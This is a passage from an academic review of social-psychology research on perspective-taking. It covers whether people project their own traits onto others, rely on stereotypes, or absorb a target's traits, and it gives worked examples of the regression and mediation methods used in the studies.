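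In a second experiment, 38 undergraduates completed sentences about Robert's behaviour. Detached readers tended to attribute his behaviour to his lasting character when it fit the stereotype, but not when it went against it. The imaginers were more willing to attribute the unexpected behaviour to his character too. In two mock interviews, imaginers testing whether someone was an extravert or an introvert sought more evidence against the suggestion than other interviewers did.

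A fall in stereotyping is weak evidence of projection, because noticing facts that contradict a stereotype has the same effect. Someone who notices that a doctor has forgotten an appointment will stereotype doctors less without attributing their own traits to the doctor. That explanation fits less well for the students who wrote about the old man at the newspaper stand, because they had only a photograph of him. They had to make up his day, and their own lives were an obvious source of material.

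Perspective-taking instructions do not automatically produce self-other overlap. Wang and colleagues (2018) found that perspective-taking increased overlap with the target's group, and thereby reduced stereotyping, when people were highly motivated to form new relationships. They link this motive to settings where people can easily change their friends and associates.

### Self-esteem as a test of direction

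Self-esteem can be used to test whether people give a target their own traits, without counting shared traits. If they do, people who think well of themselves should view the target more favorably, because they would be giving the target traits they consider good, such as competence and kindness. If people only took traits from the target, their opinion of themselves would change, but there would be no particular reason for their earlier self-esteem to affect how they viewed the target.

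Galinsky and Ku tested this in two experiments published in 2004, with the elderly as the group. Among people who took an old person's perspective, those with high self-esteem evaluated the group more favourably than those with low self-esteem. Self-esteem made no such difference among people who had not taken anyone's perspective. The pattern appeared both when the researchers measured people's usual self-esteem and when they temporarily altered it. Altering it helps rule out other explanations, because people who usually think well of themselves differ from others in many ways. They might, for example, be more sociable or less easily upset by thoughts of old age.

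Self-esteem predicted favourable ratings only among people who had tried to imagine an old person's life, not in the control group. If confident people were generous to everybody, self-esteem would have predicted favourable ratings in both groups. Galinsky and Ku found some irony in the result, because perspective-taking improves opinions of an out-group through people's egocentrism.

Todd and Burgmer (2013), in *Perspective taking and automatic intergroup evaluation change*, applied the same logic to quick reactions, which are harder to control than ratings. They mainly used the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. If someone sorts faster when pleasant words share a key with German names rather than Turkish names, researchers infer an automatic preference for Germans. A version with words such as "me" and "mine" measures how closely people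 associate themselves with each group.

In their first experiment, 40 German students, none of whom identified as Turkish, wrote for five minutes about a young Turkish man's day. Some imagined his thoughts and feelings, and others wrote as casual observers. Those who imagined his thoughts and feelings showed a weaker preference for Germans (0.42 against 0.75) and associated themselves more closely with Turks (−0.27 against −0.51, where a negative score means a closer association with Germans).

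The second result is ambiguous, as any overlap score is, because either the students' view of Turks or their view of themselves may have changed. To test whether the link could change feelings about the group, Todd and Burgmer did not ask participants to imagine anything. They flashed "I" and then "Turkish" on a screen for 13 milliseconds each, forty times, while participants sorted letters. Afterwards, these participants showed a weaker preference for Germans over Turks than did participants who had seen only one of the two words. In a follow-up with a different test, they found that the change came from warmer reactions to Turks, with no change in reactions to Germans.

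The next two experiments provide the evidence on direction. In the first, 58 students took a test of their automatic feelings about themselves before they wrote about the Turkish man. Imagining him strongly reduced the preference for Germans among students with very positive feelings about themselves, but had practically no effect among those with less positive feelings.

In the other experiment, the researchers flashed "I" followed either by insults such as "lazy" and "stupid" or by neutral words such as "chair". The 81 students then wrote about an elderly man, with or without instructions to imagine his perspective. Imagining his perspective reduced their preference for young over old people if they had seen the neutral words, but not the insults.

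The self-evaluation scores make the second result more puzzling. In a check on twenty other students, those who saw insults averaged 0.57, compared with 0.91 for those who saw neutral words. A score of 0.57 is still clearly positive, and it is close to the average of 0.61 among the students who wrote about the Turkish man. In that experiment, imagining had reduced bias on average. If good feelings about oneself simply carry over to the group, the insulted students should have become somewhat warmer toward old people, but they did not. The scores may be imprecise, since the check included only twenty students. The insults might also have interfered in some other way, for example by making the students reluctant to think about themselves.

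Todd and Burgmer found no evidence that empathy explained their results. In their last experiment, with American students and a young Black man as the target, reactions to Black people were still warmer a day later, while reactions to Asians had not changed. Reactions to White people had also become warmer by the second day. The researchers had not expected this, and it does not follow from their account.

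These experiments make a good case that people's opinion of themselves affects how much imagining someone improves their opinion of that person's group. However, the researchers measured goodwill toward the group, not whether students attributed their own traits to it. A student can extend her good opinion of herself to Turks without supposing that they share her tidiness or shyness. The researchers also did not measure the students' feelings about themselves a second time, so they could not tell whether students who associated themselves with a group they disliked came to like themselves a little less, which would be closer to absorption.

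### Fourteen people in a scanner

In *Taking Another Person's Perspective Increases Self-Referential Neural Processing* (2008), Ames, Jenkins and colleagues looked for the same blurring in the brain. Earlier studies had found that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the lower middle of the forehead, responds more strongly when people think about themselves than about others. If imagining being someone makes people treat that person as they treat themselves, this area should respond more strongly when they later think about that person.

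Fourteen participants saw photographs of two strangers and spent five minutes writing about each one's experience of a common event, such as meeting a friend for lunch. For one stranger, they imagined being the person. For the other, they looked for clues to what the person might be like and how he or she might experience the event. First-person pronouns made up 10.4% of the words when participants imagined being the stranger and 0.5% when they looked for clues, which confirmed that they had followed the instructions.

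In the scanner, participants then answered the same questions about each stranger and themselves, such as whether the person would enjoy video games or prefer autumn to spring. The area responded more strongly to the stranger they had imagined being than to the other one, a moderate difference of 0.64 standard deviations. The researchers found nearly the same difference when they located the area with a separate task, in which participants judged whether adjectives described themselves or a famous person. This makes it less likely that they had picked the area because it happened to show the effect.

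The study had only fourteen participants, and each imagined being only one person. They had also just written about that person as "I", so the activity might come from remembering their own essays. Even a large and flawless version of the study would not show whether the area responded more because people were consulting their own tastes to guess the stranger's, because they had taken on something of the stranger, or because, as Gordon suggests, the brain had not distinguished between the two.

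Ames and colleagues could have narrowed this down, because participants gave both their own preferences and their guesses about the strangers. If people project more onto someone they have imagined being, their guesses about that person should be closer to their own preferences. But Ames and colleagues report only the brain responses, and we can't infer from those alone what participants believed about the strangers.

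### Similar and dissimilar targets

Todd, Simpson and Tamir reported in 2016 that perspective-taking can either increase or reduce projection. In two experiments, they varied how similar the target was to the participant and compared people who deliberately imagined the target's perspective with a control group. Participants who imagined a dissimilar target's perspective projected more of their own traits and preferences than the control group did, while those who imagined a similar target's perspective projected less. The researchers explain this with their flexible self-application hypothesis, proposing that how people use self-knowledge when they take a perspective depends on how much the target resembles them.

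The result makes sense because, without instructions, people already project more onto those who resemble them. A woman asked to imagine a close colleague's point of view may look for differences she would otherwise have ignored. With a much older stranger, the same instruction may lead her to consult her own feelings, when she would otherwise have thought only about what old people are like.

A small calculation shows why this matters for reading other experiments. Suppose someone guesses how much a target likes opera by averaging her own liking, S, with everything else she has to go on, G. If w is the weight she gives herself, her guess is

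wS + (1 − w)G.

Let S be 6 and G be 2, and suppose that w is normally 0.6 for a similar target and 0.2 for a dissimilar one. Her guesses will be 4.4 and 2.8. If perspective-taking changes both weights to 0.4, both guesses become 3.6. She now projects less in one case and more in the other, but her average guess was 3.6 before and is 3.6 after. A researcher who mixed the two kinds of target would conclude that perspective-taking had done nothing. (The real shifts need not be equal, and the two weights need not meet in the middle.)

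Most of the experiments on stereotyping asked participants to imagine someone from a group they did not belong to. Students imagined an elderly man, and Germans imagined a young Turk. Todd, Simpson and Tamir would predict more projection in these cases, but a man who imagines his brother's point of view may well project less than he did before. Together, the experiments therefore give too simple an impression of what perspective-taking does.

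The original experiments are harder to explain this way. Davis and colleagues varied the instructions and whether observers were distracted, but not how similar the stranger was to the observer. The stranger was of the observer's own sex and came from no stereotyped group, which suggests a fairly similar target, yet projection increased. Perhaps observers saw any stranger as rather unlike themselves, or perhaps they knew too little about the stranger to find differences when they looked for them. An observer who has just met someone can correct a first guess only with another guess, because he lacks the evidence he would have about a colleague of ten years.

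### Taking a perspective and getting one

None of these experiments tested whether the imaginers judged the target accurately. Projection can make judgments more or less accurate, depending on how similar the two people are and how much the imaginer already projects. Few of Hoch's participants projected too much onto their spouses and most projected too little, so an instruction that reduced projection in such people would make most of them use even less of the relevant information they had about themselves. With dissimilar targets, slightly more projection might help people who had been ignoring what they had in common with the target, but it would mislead those who had little in common with the target.

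In twenty-five experiments published in 2018, Eyal, Steffel and Epley directly tested whether perspective-taking improves accuracy. Participants judged emotions from faces and postures, told real smiles from fake ones, tried to detect lies, and predicted their spouses' preferences and attitudes. Perspective-taking did not consistently improve accuracy. Overall, if anything, it made people slightly less accurate, and it sometimes made them more confident. Most people who heard the tasks described expected it to help.

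The researchers did find that perspective-taking reduced egocentric bias, as one would expect from Todd, Simpson and Tamir's result, at least for spouses. But whatever participants used in place of their own view was no more accurate. In the last experiment, people became more accurate when they could talk to the other person and ask what he or she thought, but trying to imagine it did not help.

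## Ames, 2004: when people project and when they stereotype

A student wondering whether a lawyer would enjoy karaoke might project by asking herself whether she would enjoy it, or stereotype by recalling that lawyers seem stiff.

Daniel Ames, a psychologist at Columbia University (not the Ames of the brain-scanning study), proposed in 2004 that people project more and stereotype less when they begin with a general sense that a target is like them. When they begin with a sense that the target is different, they do the reverse. The sense of similarity can be vague and unrelated to the question. If the student learns that the lawyer grew up in her town, the model predicts that she will rely more on her own feelings about karaoke, although a person's hometown is very weak evidence of whether they like to sing.

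### Separating the self from the stereotype

To test the model, a researcher has to work out how much each source contributed to a guess. Comparing the student's guess about the lawyer with her own answer isn't enough. If she dislikes karaoke, believes that lawyers dislike it, and guesses that this lawyer dislikes it, her guess fits both sources equally well.

For each of many questions in Ames's measure, participants rate what the target thinks, what they themselves think, and what a typical member of the target's group thinks. A separate regression for each participant then gives the mix of self-ratings and group ratings that best reproduces their ratings of the target.

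Call the correlation between her target ratings and her self-ratings r_ts, the correlation between her target ratings and her group ratings r_tg, and the correlation between her self-ratings and her group ratings r_sg. Write b_s for the weight on the self and b_g for the weight on the group. Each raw correlation with the target has a direct part and a part that runs through the other source:

r_ts = b_s + b_g × r_sg

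r_tg = b_g + b_s × r_sg

Solving the two equations gives the self weight,

b_s = (r_ts − r_tg × r_sg) / (1 − r_sg²),

and swapping r_ts and r_tg gives the group weight. Suppose r_ts is 0.6, r_tg is 0.5 and r_sg is 0.3. The self weight is (0.6 − 0.15) / 0.91, or 0.49, and the group weight is (0.5 − 0.18) / 0.91, or 0.35. If the student's own rating on some question were one standard deviation higher and her rating of lawyers were the same, her rating of this lawyer would be about half a standard deviation higher. She does some of both, but leans toward projection.

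The regression improves on a simple overlap score because it removes the agreement that comes from the stereotype, but it does not show whether the remaining similarity comes from projection or absorption. If a participant rates the lawyer before herself, and her self-ratings move toward her ratings of him, absorption will raise her self weight.

### Experiments that manipulated similarity

Ames reported three studies in support of the model. People who felt more similar to a target projected more and stereotyped less.

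Projection could also cause people to feel similar to a target. A student who has just attributed her own opinions to the lawyer may, when asked, say that he is similar to her. Ames therefore needed to change how similar people felt to a target and see whether their guesses changed. In one of his manipulations, some participants listed ways they resembled the target and others listed ways they differed. Participants projected after listing resemblances and stereotyped after listing differences. Both tasks made participants think about themselves, so self-focus alone doesn't explain the result.

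Ames also used response times to study how people arrive at their guesses. If the student starts from her own answer when she judges a similar person and from the stereotype when she judges a dissimilar one, she should take longer to give answers far from that starting point. Tamir and Mitchell later found this pattern for judgments of similar people.

Ames also published three studies that year on guesses about whole groups. People who felt more similar to a group projected more onto it and relied less on stereotypes of it, whether it was an in-group or an out-group. This could explain the in-group findings in research on false consensus. Nurses may project onto fellow nurses because they feel similar to them, and they would also project onto accountants if accountants seemed similar.

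### Whether one strategy displaces the other

Similarity could raise projection and lower stereotyping as two separate effects. Ames also reports evidence for a stronger claim, that the two strategies may be alternatives, so that people who use more of one use less of the other. An obvious test is whether participants with a high self weight tend to have a low group weight.

When self-ratings and group ratings agree, the regression itself tends to produce a strong negative correlation between the two weights, because both are used to explain the same target ratings, so finding such a correlation is not decisive. In the table, r_ts stays at 0.6 while r_tg rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a difference that a few careless answers could produce.

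| r_sg | r_tg | Self weight | Group weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The agreement between target and self is the same in all four rows. A small rise in r_tg hardly affects the student's self weight when she sees herself as moderately similar to a typical lawyer (0.3), but cuts it by two fifths when she sees herself as very similar to one (0.8).

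The table reflects a general rule that in a regression with two predictors, the chance errors in the two weights correlate at −r_sg. Suppose every student used the same mix of self and stereotype, and their estimated weights differed only through noise. The weights would then correlate across students at about −.3 if r_sg were 0.3 and about −.7 if it were 0.7, even though no one had traded one strategy for the other. For students who thought of themselves as the opposite of a fraternity member, r_sg would be negative and noise would make the two weights rise and fall together. So how strongly a negative correlation indicates a trade-off between strategies depends on how closely self-ratings resemble stereotypes and how much of the variation in the weights is noise.

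Asking more questions reduces the noise. With ten questions and the correlations of the worked example, the standard error of the self weight is about 0.29, so an estimate of 0.49 could reflect almost no projection or a great deal. With a hundred questions, the standard error falls to about 0.08.

Standardising the weights also links them negatively, even when self-ratings and group ratings are unrelated. Suppose both sets of ratings have a variance of 1, and the student's guess is 0.4 times her self-rating plus 0.4 times her rating of lawyers, plus noise with a variance of 0.5. Both standardised weights are then 0.44. If she doubles her reliance on her self-rating to 0.8 and uses the stereotype as before, her guesses vary more, so her standardised group weight falls by a fifth, to 0.35, while her self weight rises to 0.70.

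A researcher could avoid the first problem by estimating the self weight from half of the questions and the group weight from the other half, and could avoid the second by using unstandardised weights. Without these precautions, a negative correlation between the weights is weak evidence that people trade one strategy for the other, but it would be just as premature to conclude that they don't. The earlier formula for the opera-lover's guess, wS + (1 − w)G, assumed displacement because the two weights had to sum to one. Ames's regression at least allows a person to use both sources heavily or to use neither.

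Experiments that push people toward one source are more informative. Ames, Mor and Toma (2013), in *The double-edge of similarity and difference mindsets*, built on an earlier finding that people stereotype less when they are in the habit of looking for differences. Someone in a "difference mindset" compares the lawyer with lawyers in general, notices how he differs, and moves her judgment away from the stereotype. Ames, Mor and Toma reasoned that she might equally compare him with herself, and that looking for differences should then move her judgment away from her own views.

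In two studies, Ames varied whether participants looked for similarities or differences, and whether they had the group or themselves in mind. Looking for differences led to less stereotyping and more projection when participants had the group in mind, but to more stereotyping and less projection when they had themselves in mind. A general fact about regression weights can't explain why the same mindset had opposite effects in the two conditions. It could still explain part of the trade-off between stereotyping and projection within each condition, if the mindset directly changed only one weight and the other shifted for arithmetical reasons.

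The reversal also complicates the advice one might take from Ames's earlier studies. Telling someone to notice how a lawyer differs will not reliably make her stereotype him, because she may look for ways he differs from other lawyers.

### Guessing an opponent's intentions

A wrong guess about whether a lawyer likes karaoke has no consequences, but in a negotiation, a guess about the other person can decide what someone does. In *Mind-reading in strategic interaction*, Ames, Weber and Zou (2012) tested the model in four situations where people had to anticipate someone with partly opposed interests.

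In one study, Americans answered questions about Chinese attitudes toward military escalation. The study built on research into perceptual dilemmas, in which both countries would prefer to disarm together but each believes the other would rather arm. An American who prefers mutual restraint and projects that preference will expect the Chinese to share it. If he relies on a stereotype of China as an ambitious rival, he will expect escalation and may favour it himself as a precaution.

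Another study adapted the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both betray. It paired participants with members of an out-group. A third study used the ultimatum game, with men and women judging partners of the opposite sex. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The proposer wants to offer the least her partner will accept. Suppose she would refuse anything below $4 out of $10, but thinks men are mercenary and would take $2. If her partner seems similar to her, she may offer $4. If he seems different, she may offer $2 and get nothing if he, like her, would refuse less than $4.

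The fourth study manipulated both perceived similarity and the stereotype of the other person, in a setting where one party acts on behalf of another. This is a better design than measuring how much weight people give to projection and to stereotypes and correlating those weights. If people stereotype mainly when someone seems different from them, changing the stereotype should alter their guesses about dissimilar people more than about similar ones. Across the four studies, higher perceived similarity went with more projection and less stereotyping.

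In games, though, people may also have a motive to project. *Holding a mirror up to the self* (2012) reports five experiments on whether people project onto a partner because they believe that cooperation succeeds when partners are alike. Participants did hold that belief. Hoping to cooperate might therefore lead someone both to see her partner as similar and to assume that he shares her intentions. Perceived similarity would then correlate with projection without causing it, so studies that manipulate similarity provide stronger evidence here than those that only measure it.

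### Replications in Japan

The most serious challenge to the model came from Japan, where Ishii and Takezawa (2017) ran four replications of Ames's experiments, reported in *心的状態の推測方略* ("Strategies for inferring mental states"). Contrary to Ames's findings, participants in all four projected consistently, however similar or dissimilar the target seemed.

Ames's model allows for some projection onto dissimilar people, so such projection would not by itself refute it. The replications count against the model because similarity did not affect which strategy participants used. Four consistent failures are also harder to dismiss than one. All four come from the same two researchers, however. Japanese participants may also think about similarity differently from American ones, but Ames did not present his model as specific to Americans. Ishii and Takezawa conclude that researchers still need to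 find out which conditions lead people to use each strategy.

A smaller Japanese study had an equally awkward result. In *大学生の類似性認知が障害者の心的状態の推測方略の移行に与える影響*, which examines how students infer the feelings of disabled people, Fujimura (2020) tried to produce the shift that Ames describes. After a lecture, 179 students read a short introduction to a physically disabled person, and about half of them listed two ways they resembled the person. All of them then read a story about the person and rated, on eight items, how the person felt, how they themselves would have felt, and how a typical physically disabled person would answer.

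Fujimura had expected the students who listed similarities to project and the others to stereotype, since she had found in a 2018 study that students stereotyped disabled people regardless of similarity. Instead, both groups projected. Fujimura scored each strategy by the average squared difference between the two sets of ratings, so a lower score means the students used that strategy more.

| | Distance from own feelings (projection) | Distance from typical disabled person (stereotyping) |
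|---|---|---|
| Listed two similarities | 1.18 | 2.30 |
| Did not list similarities | 1.25 | 2.30 |

Fujimura suspects that the sample explains the lack of effect. The students were training for work in childcare, most had met disabled people on placements or in lectures, and 172 of the 179 were women. They may already have felt similar enough to the target, or favorable enough toward them, that listing two resemblances added nothing. Fujimura does not report whether the listing task made students feel any more similar to the target, so the manipulation may have failed.

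The wording of the stereotype question may also have contributed. Students read that people hold particular stereotypes about disabled people, and then had to say how a typical disabled person would answer. A student might give a cruder stereotype than she believes, and her rating of the individual would then look far from that stereotype.

Squared differences also measure something different from Ames's weights. For example, a student might think the target would feel everything she would, but less strongly.

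| Feeling | Her own rating | Typical disabled person | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyed | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Embarrassed | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Amused | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Her target ratings are always exactly two points below her own. Their average squared distance is 4 from her own ratings and 2.67 from the stereotype, so by Fujimura's method she mainly stereotypes. A regression gives a self weight of 1 and a group weight of 0, which makes her a pure projector, because it follows the pattern across questions and ignores the overall level. Neither method is wrong, but a study that uses one is not a strict test of a finding based on the other.

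### Whether it pays to project only onto similar people

Even if people project mainly onto those who seem similar to them, they may be unwise to do so. Feeling similar to someone is a useful guide only if people who feel similar also tend to agree on the matter in question.

Woo and Mitchell (2020), in *Simulation*, tested this with 193 American adults in three online studies. They cite Ames's experiments but not the Japanese replications. Participants saw photographs of two people, one from their own group and one from outside it, and rated how well 100 statements (such as "enjoy singing in the shower") applied to each person and to themselves. In the first study the groups were liberals and conservatives. In the second, participants with even-numbered birthdays were Eagles and those with odd-numbered birthdays were Rattlers. In the third, the researchers assigned participants to the Eagles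 or Rattlers at random but told them the assignment was based on a short personality test they had taken.

| Basis of the groups | Felt similarity to own-group person (1 to 10) | Felt similarity to other-group person | Statements on which the groups really differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 5.98 | 4.61 | 8 of 100 |
| Birthday | 5.34 | 4.72 | 4 of 100 |
| Supposed personality test | 6.42 | 4.67 | 0 of 100 |

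By chance alone, about five statements in a hundred should appear to separate any two groups. Liberals and conservatives therefore had nearly the same habits and tastes on these questions, and the Eagles and Rattlers did not differ beyond chance. Participants still felt closer to the person from their own group, and the more similar one person seemed compared with the other, the more closely participants' own answers predicted their guesses about that person. This supports the projection half of Ames's model. Woo and Mitchell also report an earlier experiment by Clement and Krueger, in which people who learned that someone had given the same response as them on a geometric task also expected that person to share their personality.

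However, participants rated similarity after the 100 judgments, so reverse causation is again possible. Someone who has spent several minutes attributing her own tastes to a stranger has good reason to call the stranger similar. The random groups in the third study provide better evidence. Participants' own answers predicted their guesses about the fellow Eagle or Rattler more strongly than their guesses about the other person, although the two differed only in their group label. The birthday groups showed no such difference. In the political study, the paper describes more projection onto the own-group person, but under its coding of the two groups, the printed coefficient points slightly the other way when felt similarity is held constant. Woo and Mitchell also excluded 63 people for failing checks such as identifying which group they or the strangers belonged to. The groups may have mattered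 least to these people, so excluding them could make the effect look larger than it is in general.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each guess with the average answer of the real participants in that person's group. In all three studies, guesses about people who seemed more similar were more accurate. The groups had nearly the same attitudes, so participants could have been about as accurate about both people. They seem to have been less accurate about the less similar person because they treated him as more different than he was.

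Woo and Mitchell cautiously conclude that failing to project onto dissimilar people may be a mistake. Hoch's results are consistent with this, since most of his participants would have done better to rely more on their own attitudes. In a study by Mor and colleagues that Woo and Mitchell describe, people from individualistic cultures guessed how strongly people in China hold individualistic values, and those who assumed that the Chinese were more like themselves were more accurate.

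The conclusion does not extend to every kind of question. Woo and Mitchell chose statements unrelated to the groups, and they note that people's own taste for ice cream would be a poor basis for guessing about a country where most people can't digest milk. Unlike Hoch, they didn't calculate how much weight each participant should have given to his own answers. Accuracy and projection both rose with felt similarity, but they didn't test whether telling participants to project more made them more accurate.

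In exploratory analyses, participants did not consistently project less when their own attitudes were far from the group's average. On those attitudes, they were especially wrong about people who seemed similar to them. A woman who hates ice cream, for example, would misjudge her friends more than strangers. Krueger and Clement's least typical students had made the same kind of error about people in general.

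Stereotypes can also be informative. *Reading Between the Minds* (2012) examined how well people inferred the thoughts of new mothers. Inferences that fitted the stereotype of new mothers were more accurate, particularly when the mothers' actual thoughts were stereotypical. Accuracy varied more between thoughts than between mothers or between the people guessing. The stereotype helps people guess that a new mother is worrying about her baby's sleep, but not that she is thinking about her tax return. Whether projection or stereotyping is more accurate therefore depends on what is being inferred as well as on the target, and a general sense of similarity to the target doesn't account for this.

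### Karniol's alternative: a prototype of people in general

Woo and Mitchell's Eagles and Rattlers study is a problem for the idea that people switch between projecting and stereotyping. Nobody has a stereotype of people with even-numbered birthdays, so if participants projected less onto a dissimilar Rattler, they had no ready-made beliefs about Rattlers to use instead of their own views.

One possibility is that they used beliefs about people in general. The psychologist Rachel Karniol argued in 2003 that people normally predict others this way. On her account, known as protocentrism, people have a prototype of what a person is like, which they apply to whomever they are judging, and they remember themselves by how they differ from it. For example, a student who dislikes karaoke remembers this as an exception to the rule that people generally quite enjoy it. When she guesses about the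 lawyer, she applies the general rule instead of asking whether the lawyer is like her.

This reverses the order that anchoring and adjustment assumes, because people would describe themselves by correcting their view of others, not the other way around. It also implies that descriptions of self and target can match without projection or absorption, because both draw on the same prototype. Gordon's proposal that the brain codes facts in the same way for everyone has a similar implication, though he does not suppose that people remember themselves as exceptions to a general rule.

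Ames's regression doesn't rule out the prototype, because it adjusts for beliefs about the target's group but not for beliefs about people in general. Suppose that a student's ratings of herself, of the lawyer and of lawyers as a group each consist of the prototype's value for that question plus a part specific to that person or group, and that all these parts are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Every pair of ratings then correlates at 0.5, and the self and group weights are both (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.33. She appears to project, even though in this example she didn't use her own views to rate the lawyer.

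A more typical student's departures from the prototype might have a variance of only 0.25. Her self weight would then be 0.53 and her group weight 0.17, and she would presumably say that most people are similar to her. A researcher who compared the two students would seem to find that greater perceived similarity went with more projection and less stereotyping, as Ames's model predicts, even though neither student had projected and both had used the prototype in the same way.

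Experiments that manipulate similarity are harder to explain with the prototype. People who listed resemblances to a target should have been no more typical, on average, than those who listed differences. Woo and Mitchell's random groups are also hard to explain this way, since the same participant projected more onto one stranger than onto another. It is still projection if people expect those who seem similar to share only their unusual traits, as a defender of the prototype could reply. The karaoke-hater, for example, would be projecting if she expected someone from her hometown to hate it too.

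The Japanese replications also matter here because, if similarity makes no difference to how closely people's guesses about a target follow their own answers, the best evidence against a pure prototype account becomes weaker. People's descriptions of themselves and of a target would agree to a similar degree, whoever the target was, if both descriptions came from the same general picture of people. The same would happen if people simply projected onto everyone.

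Karniol immediately had to defend her account against three commentaries, one by Krueger. In her reply, *Protocentrism Will Prevail*, she discusses which representation people use by default and what evidence could settle the question. A useful addition to Ames's procedure would be a fourth set of ratings, for people in general. In the example of the two students, including those ratings in the regression would reduce the self weight to zero. If that weight stayed well above zero for real participants who had rated themselves before meeting the target, they would be attributing something of their own to the target.

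## Galinsky, Wang and Ku, 2008: taking on the traits of the person imagined

In nine studies published in 2008, Galinsky, Wang and Ku found that people who took a target's perspective rated the traits in the target's stereotype, both flattering and unflattering, as more true of themselves. Researchers who study projection look instead at what people come to believe about the target.

### Stereotypic traits in self-ratings

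Researchers need later self-ratings to detect this kind of change, and Davis and colleagues did not collect them. A comparison group can make up for a missing first rating. If researchers randomly assign students to imagine a professor or not, the two groups should start with similar opinions of their own intelligence, so a later difference between their averages probably comes from the exercise. But the averages don't show how many people changed. If the students who imagined a professor rate themselves 0.3 points more intelligent on average, all of them may have moved by 0.3 points, or one in ten may have moved by 3.

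The self-ratings could have moved the other way. A student who thinks hard about professors may compare herself with them and feel rather unintelligent, which would make her descriptions of herself and the professor less alike.

The unflattering traits help to rule out the explanation that people just enjoy claiming good qualities. Someone who wanted to look good would claim a professor's intelligence but not a cheerleader's supposed lack of it. Wang and colleagues later applied similar reasoning to judgments of others when they compared doctors with construction workers.

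The possibility that people stay in character is harder to rule out. A student who has just written as if she were a cheerleader might answer the next questionnaire partly in that role, without believing that her answers describe her.

The exercise might also remind people of things that were already true of them. Most students have been both studious and frivolous, and one who imagines a professor may more easily recall her evenings in the library. Laurent (2010), in his dissertation *Perspective Taking, Stereotyping, Prejudice, and Behavioral Explanations*, describes a theory by Wheeler and colleagues that treats the imagined person as a prime, a cue that brings related ideas to mind. The prime may activate matching information already in the self-concept, or it may add new information. Her rating of her own studiousness rises in both cases, and both fit the definition of absorption. But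 a reminder can raise her rating only as far as her memories allow, whereas new information could give her a trait for which she has no evidence.

### Test scores, and the role of liking

Galinsky, Wang and Ku also found changes in behaviour. People who took a professor's perspective did better on an analytic task, and people who took a cheerleader's did worse. Related priming effects have not replicated well. In an older experiment, people who had thought about a typical professor answered more trivia questions correctly than people who had thought about football hooligans. When O'Donnell and colleagues pooled results from 23 laboratories in 2018, the difference was only 0.14 percentage points. This is a reason to trust the 2008 self-ratings more than the test scores, though it does not refute the 2008 result, because thinking about professors is not the same as imagining being one.

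Perspective-taking also makes people like the target, and people may imitate those they like. The researchers therefore tested whether the behaviour depended on liking the target or on including the stereotype in the self. They used mediation analysis, which splits the total effect of an instruction, c, into a part that runs through some measured change and a part that does not:

c = c′ + a × b.

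Here a is how much the instruction alters the measured change, b is how much behaviour differs for each one-point difference in that change among people given the same instruction, and c′ is the instruction's effect on behaviour that the measured change doesn't account for.

Galinsky, Wang and Ku found that inclusion of the stereotype in the self mediated the effects on behaviour, and liking did not. In an invented example, students who imagine a professor solve three more problems than the others and rate themselves half a point cleverer. If each point of self-rated cleverness goes with four more problems solved, the change in self-concept accounts for 0.5 × 4 = 2 of the three extra problems. If the same students also like the professor a full point more, but liking goes with no extra problems, liking accounts for 1 × 0 = 0.

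The comparison is somewhat biased against liking as an explanation. A student's opinion of her own cleverness is obviously connected to how well she does on an analytic task, whatever she has been imagining, but her fondness for a professor hardly is. The researchers also could not assign students a level of self-rated cleverness, so something else, such as a confident mood, might have raised both the self-ratings and the scores. The analysis makes it unlikely that liking explains the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the change in self-concept caused it.

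### One purpose for both directions

Three years earlier, Galinsky, Ku and Wang had proposed that projection and absorption both help people to form social bonds and coordinate. In their model, people who take another's perspective apply the self to the other person, which makes them stereotype that person less. They also include the other person in the self, which makes them behave more as they expect that person to behave. A stereotype is useful for this purpose because it gives people a crude prediction of how a stranger will act.

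A young woman about to spend an afternoon with an elderly neighbour will probably talk to him with more interest if she credits him with some of her own curiosity. If she also slows her walk and drops her slang, the afternoon may go more smoothly.

The model explains why the same instruction should reduce stereotyping of others while increasing the perspective-taker's own stereotypical behaviour. It also fits Wang and colleagues' later finding that perspective-taking increased overlap with the target's group among people eager to form new relationships.

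The social-bond account has more trouble explaining behaviour that doesn't help people get along. A student who does badly on an analytic task after imagining a cheerleader has not helped the two of them get along, since no cheerleader is present. Coordination also often requires people to do different things, as when one person talks and the other listens. A defender could reply that matching other people usually works well enough to become a habit, which then persists in the laboratory even though it has no use there. That is plausible, but if the theory treats useless matching as a by-product, some other result must be able to refute it. One test would be to tell half the participants that they are about to meet the target. If absorption exists to support social bonds, it should be stronger in that half.

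### Judging others less by the stereotype while acting it out more

Ku, Wang and Galinsky (2010), in *Perception through a perspective-taking lens*, looked for both directions in the same people. Participants wrote about an African American, and the researchers then measured how aggressively the participants behaved and how aggressive they judged others to be. Those with a stronger tendency to take other people's perspectives behaved more aggressively but judged others as less aggressive.

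The link with aggressive behaviour is surprising, because earlier research that Laurent reviews had tied perspective-taking to less aggression between people. If habitual perspective-takers were simply gentler, they would have judged others as less aggressive and also behaved less aggressively themselves. The result also fits poorly with the 2005 model, because aggression makes it harder to form friendships.

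Perspective-takers who had written about an elderly man walked more slowly and became more conservative, but they judged others as less dependent. The researchers found this split between judgment and behaviour whether they measured perspective-taking or instructed people to do it, and in both American and Singaporean participants. The order of the judgments and the behaviour did not matter either, which helps to rule out a contrast effect, where someone who has just been aggressive finds everybody else mild.

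The aggression study is the better test of the two directions because the behaviour and the judgment concern the same trait. Slow walking and dependence are both part of the stereotype of old age, but a person could adopt the slow walk and reject the dependence for reasons unrelated to self and other. Walking speed has also proved problematic as a measure. When Doyen and colleagues repeated a well-known priming experiment in 2012, people who had read words about old age walked more slowly only if the experimenters expected them to.

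Judging others less by a stereotype while acting it out more can look like a contradiction, but the two changes are compatible. Suppose a participant rates himself 2 for aggressiveness on a seven-point scale and the target 6. If imagining the target moves his self-rating a fraction k of the way toward his rating of the target, his new self-rating is

S₁ = S₀ + k(T − S₀).

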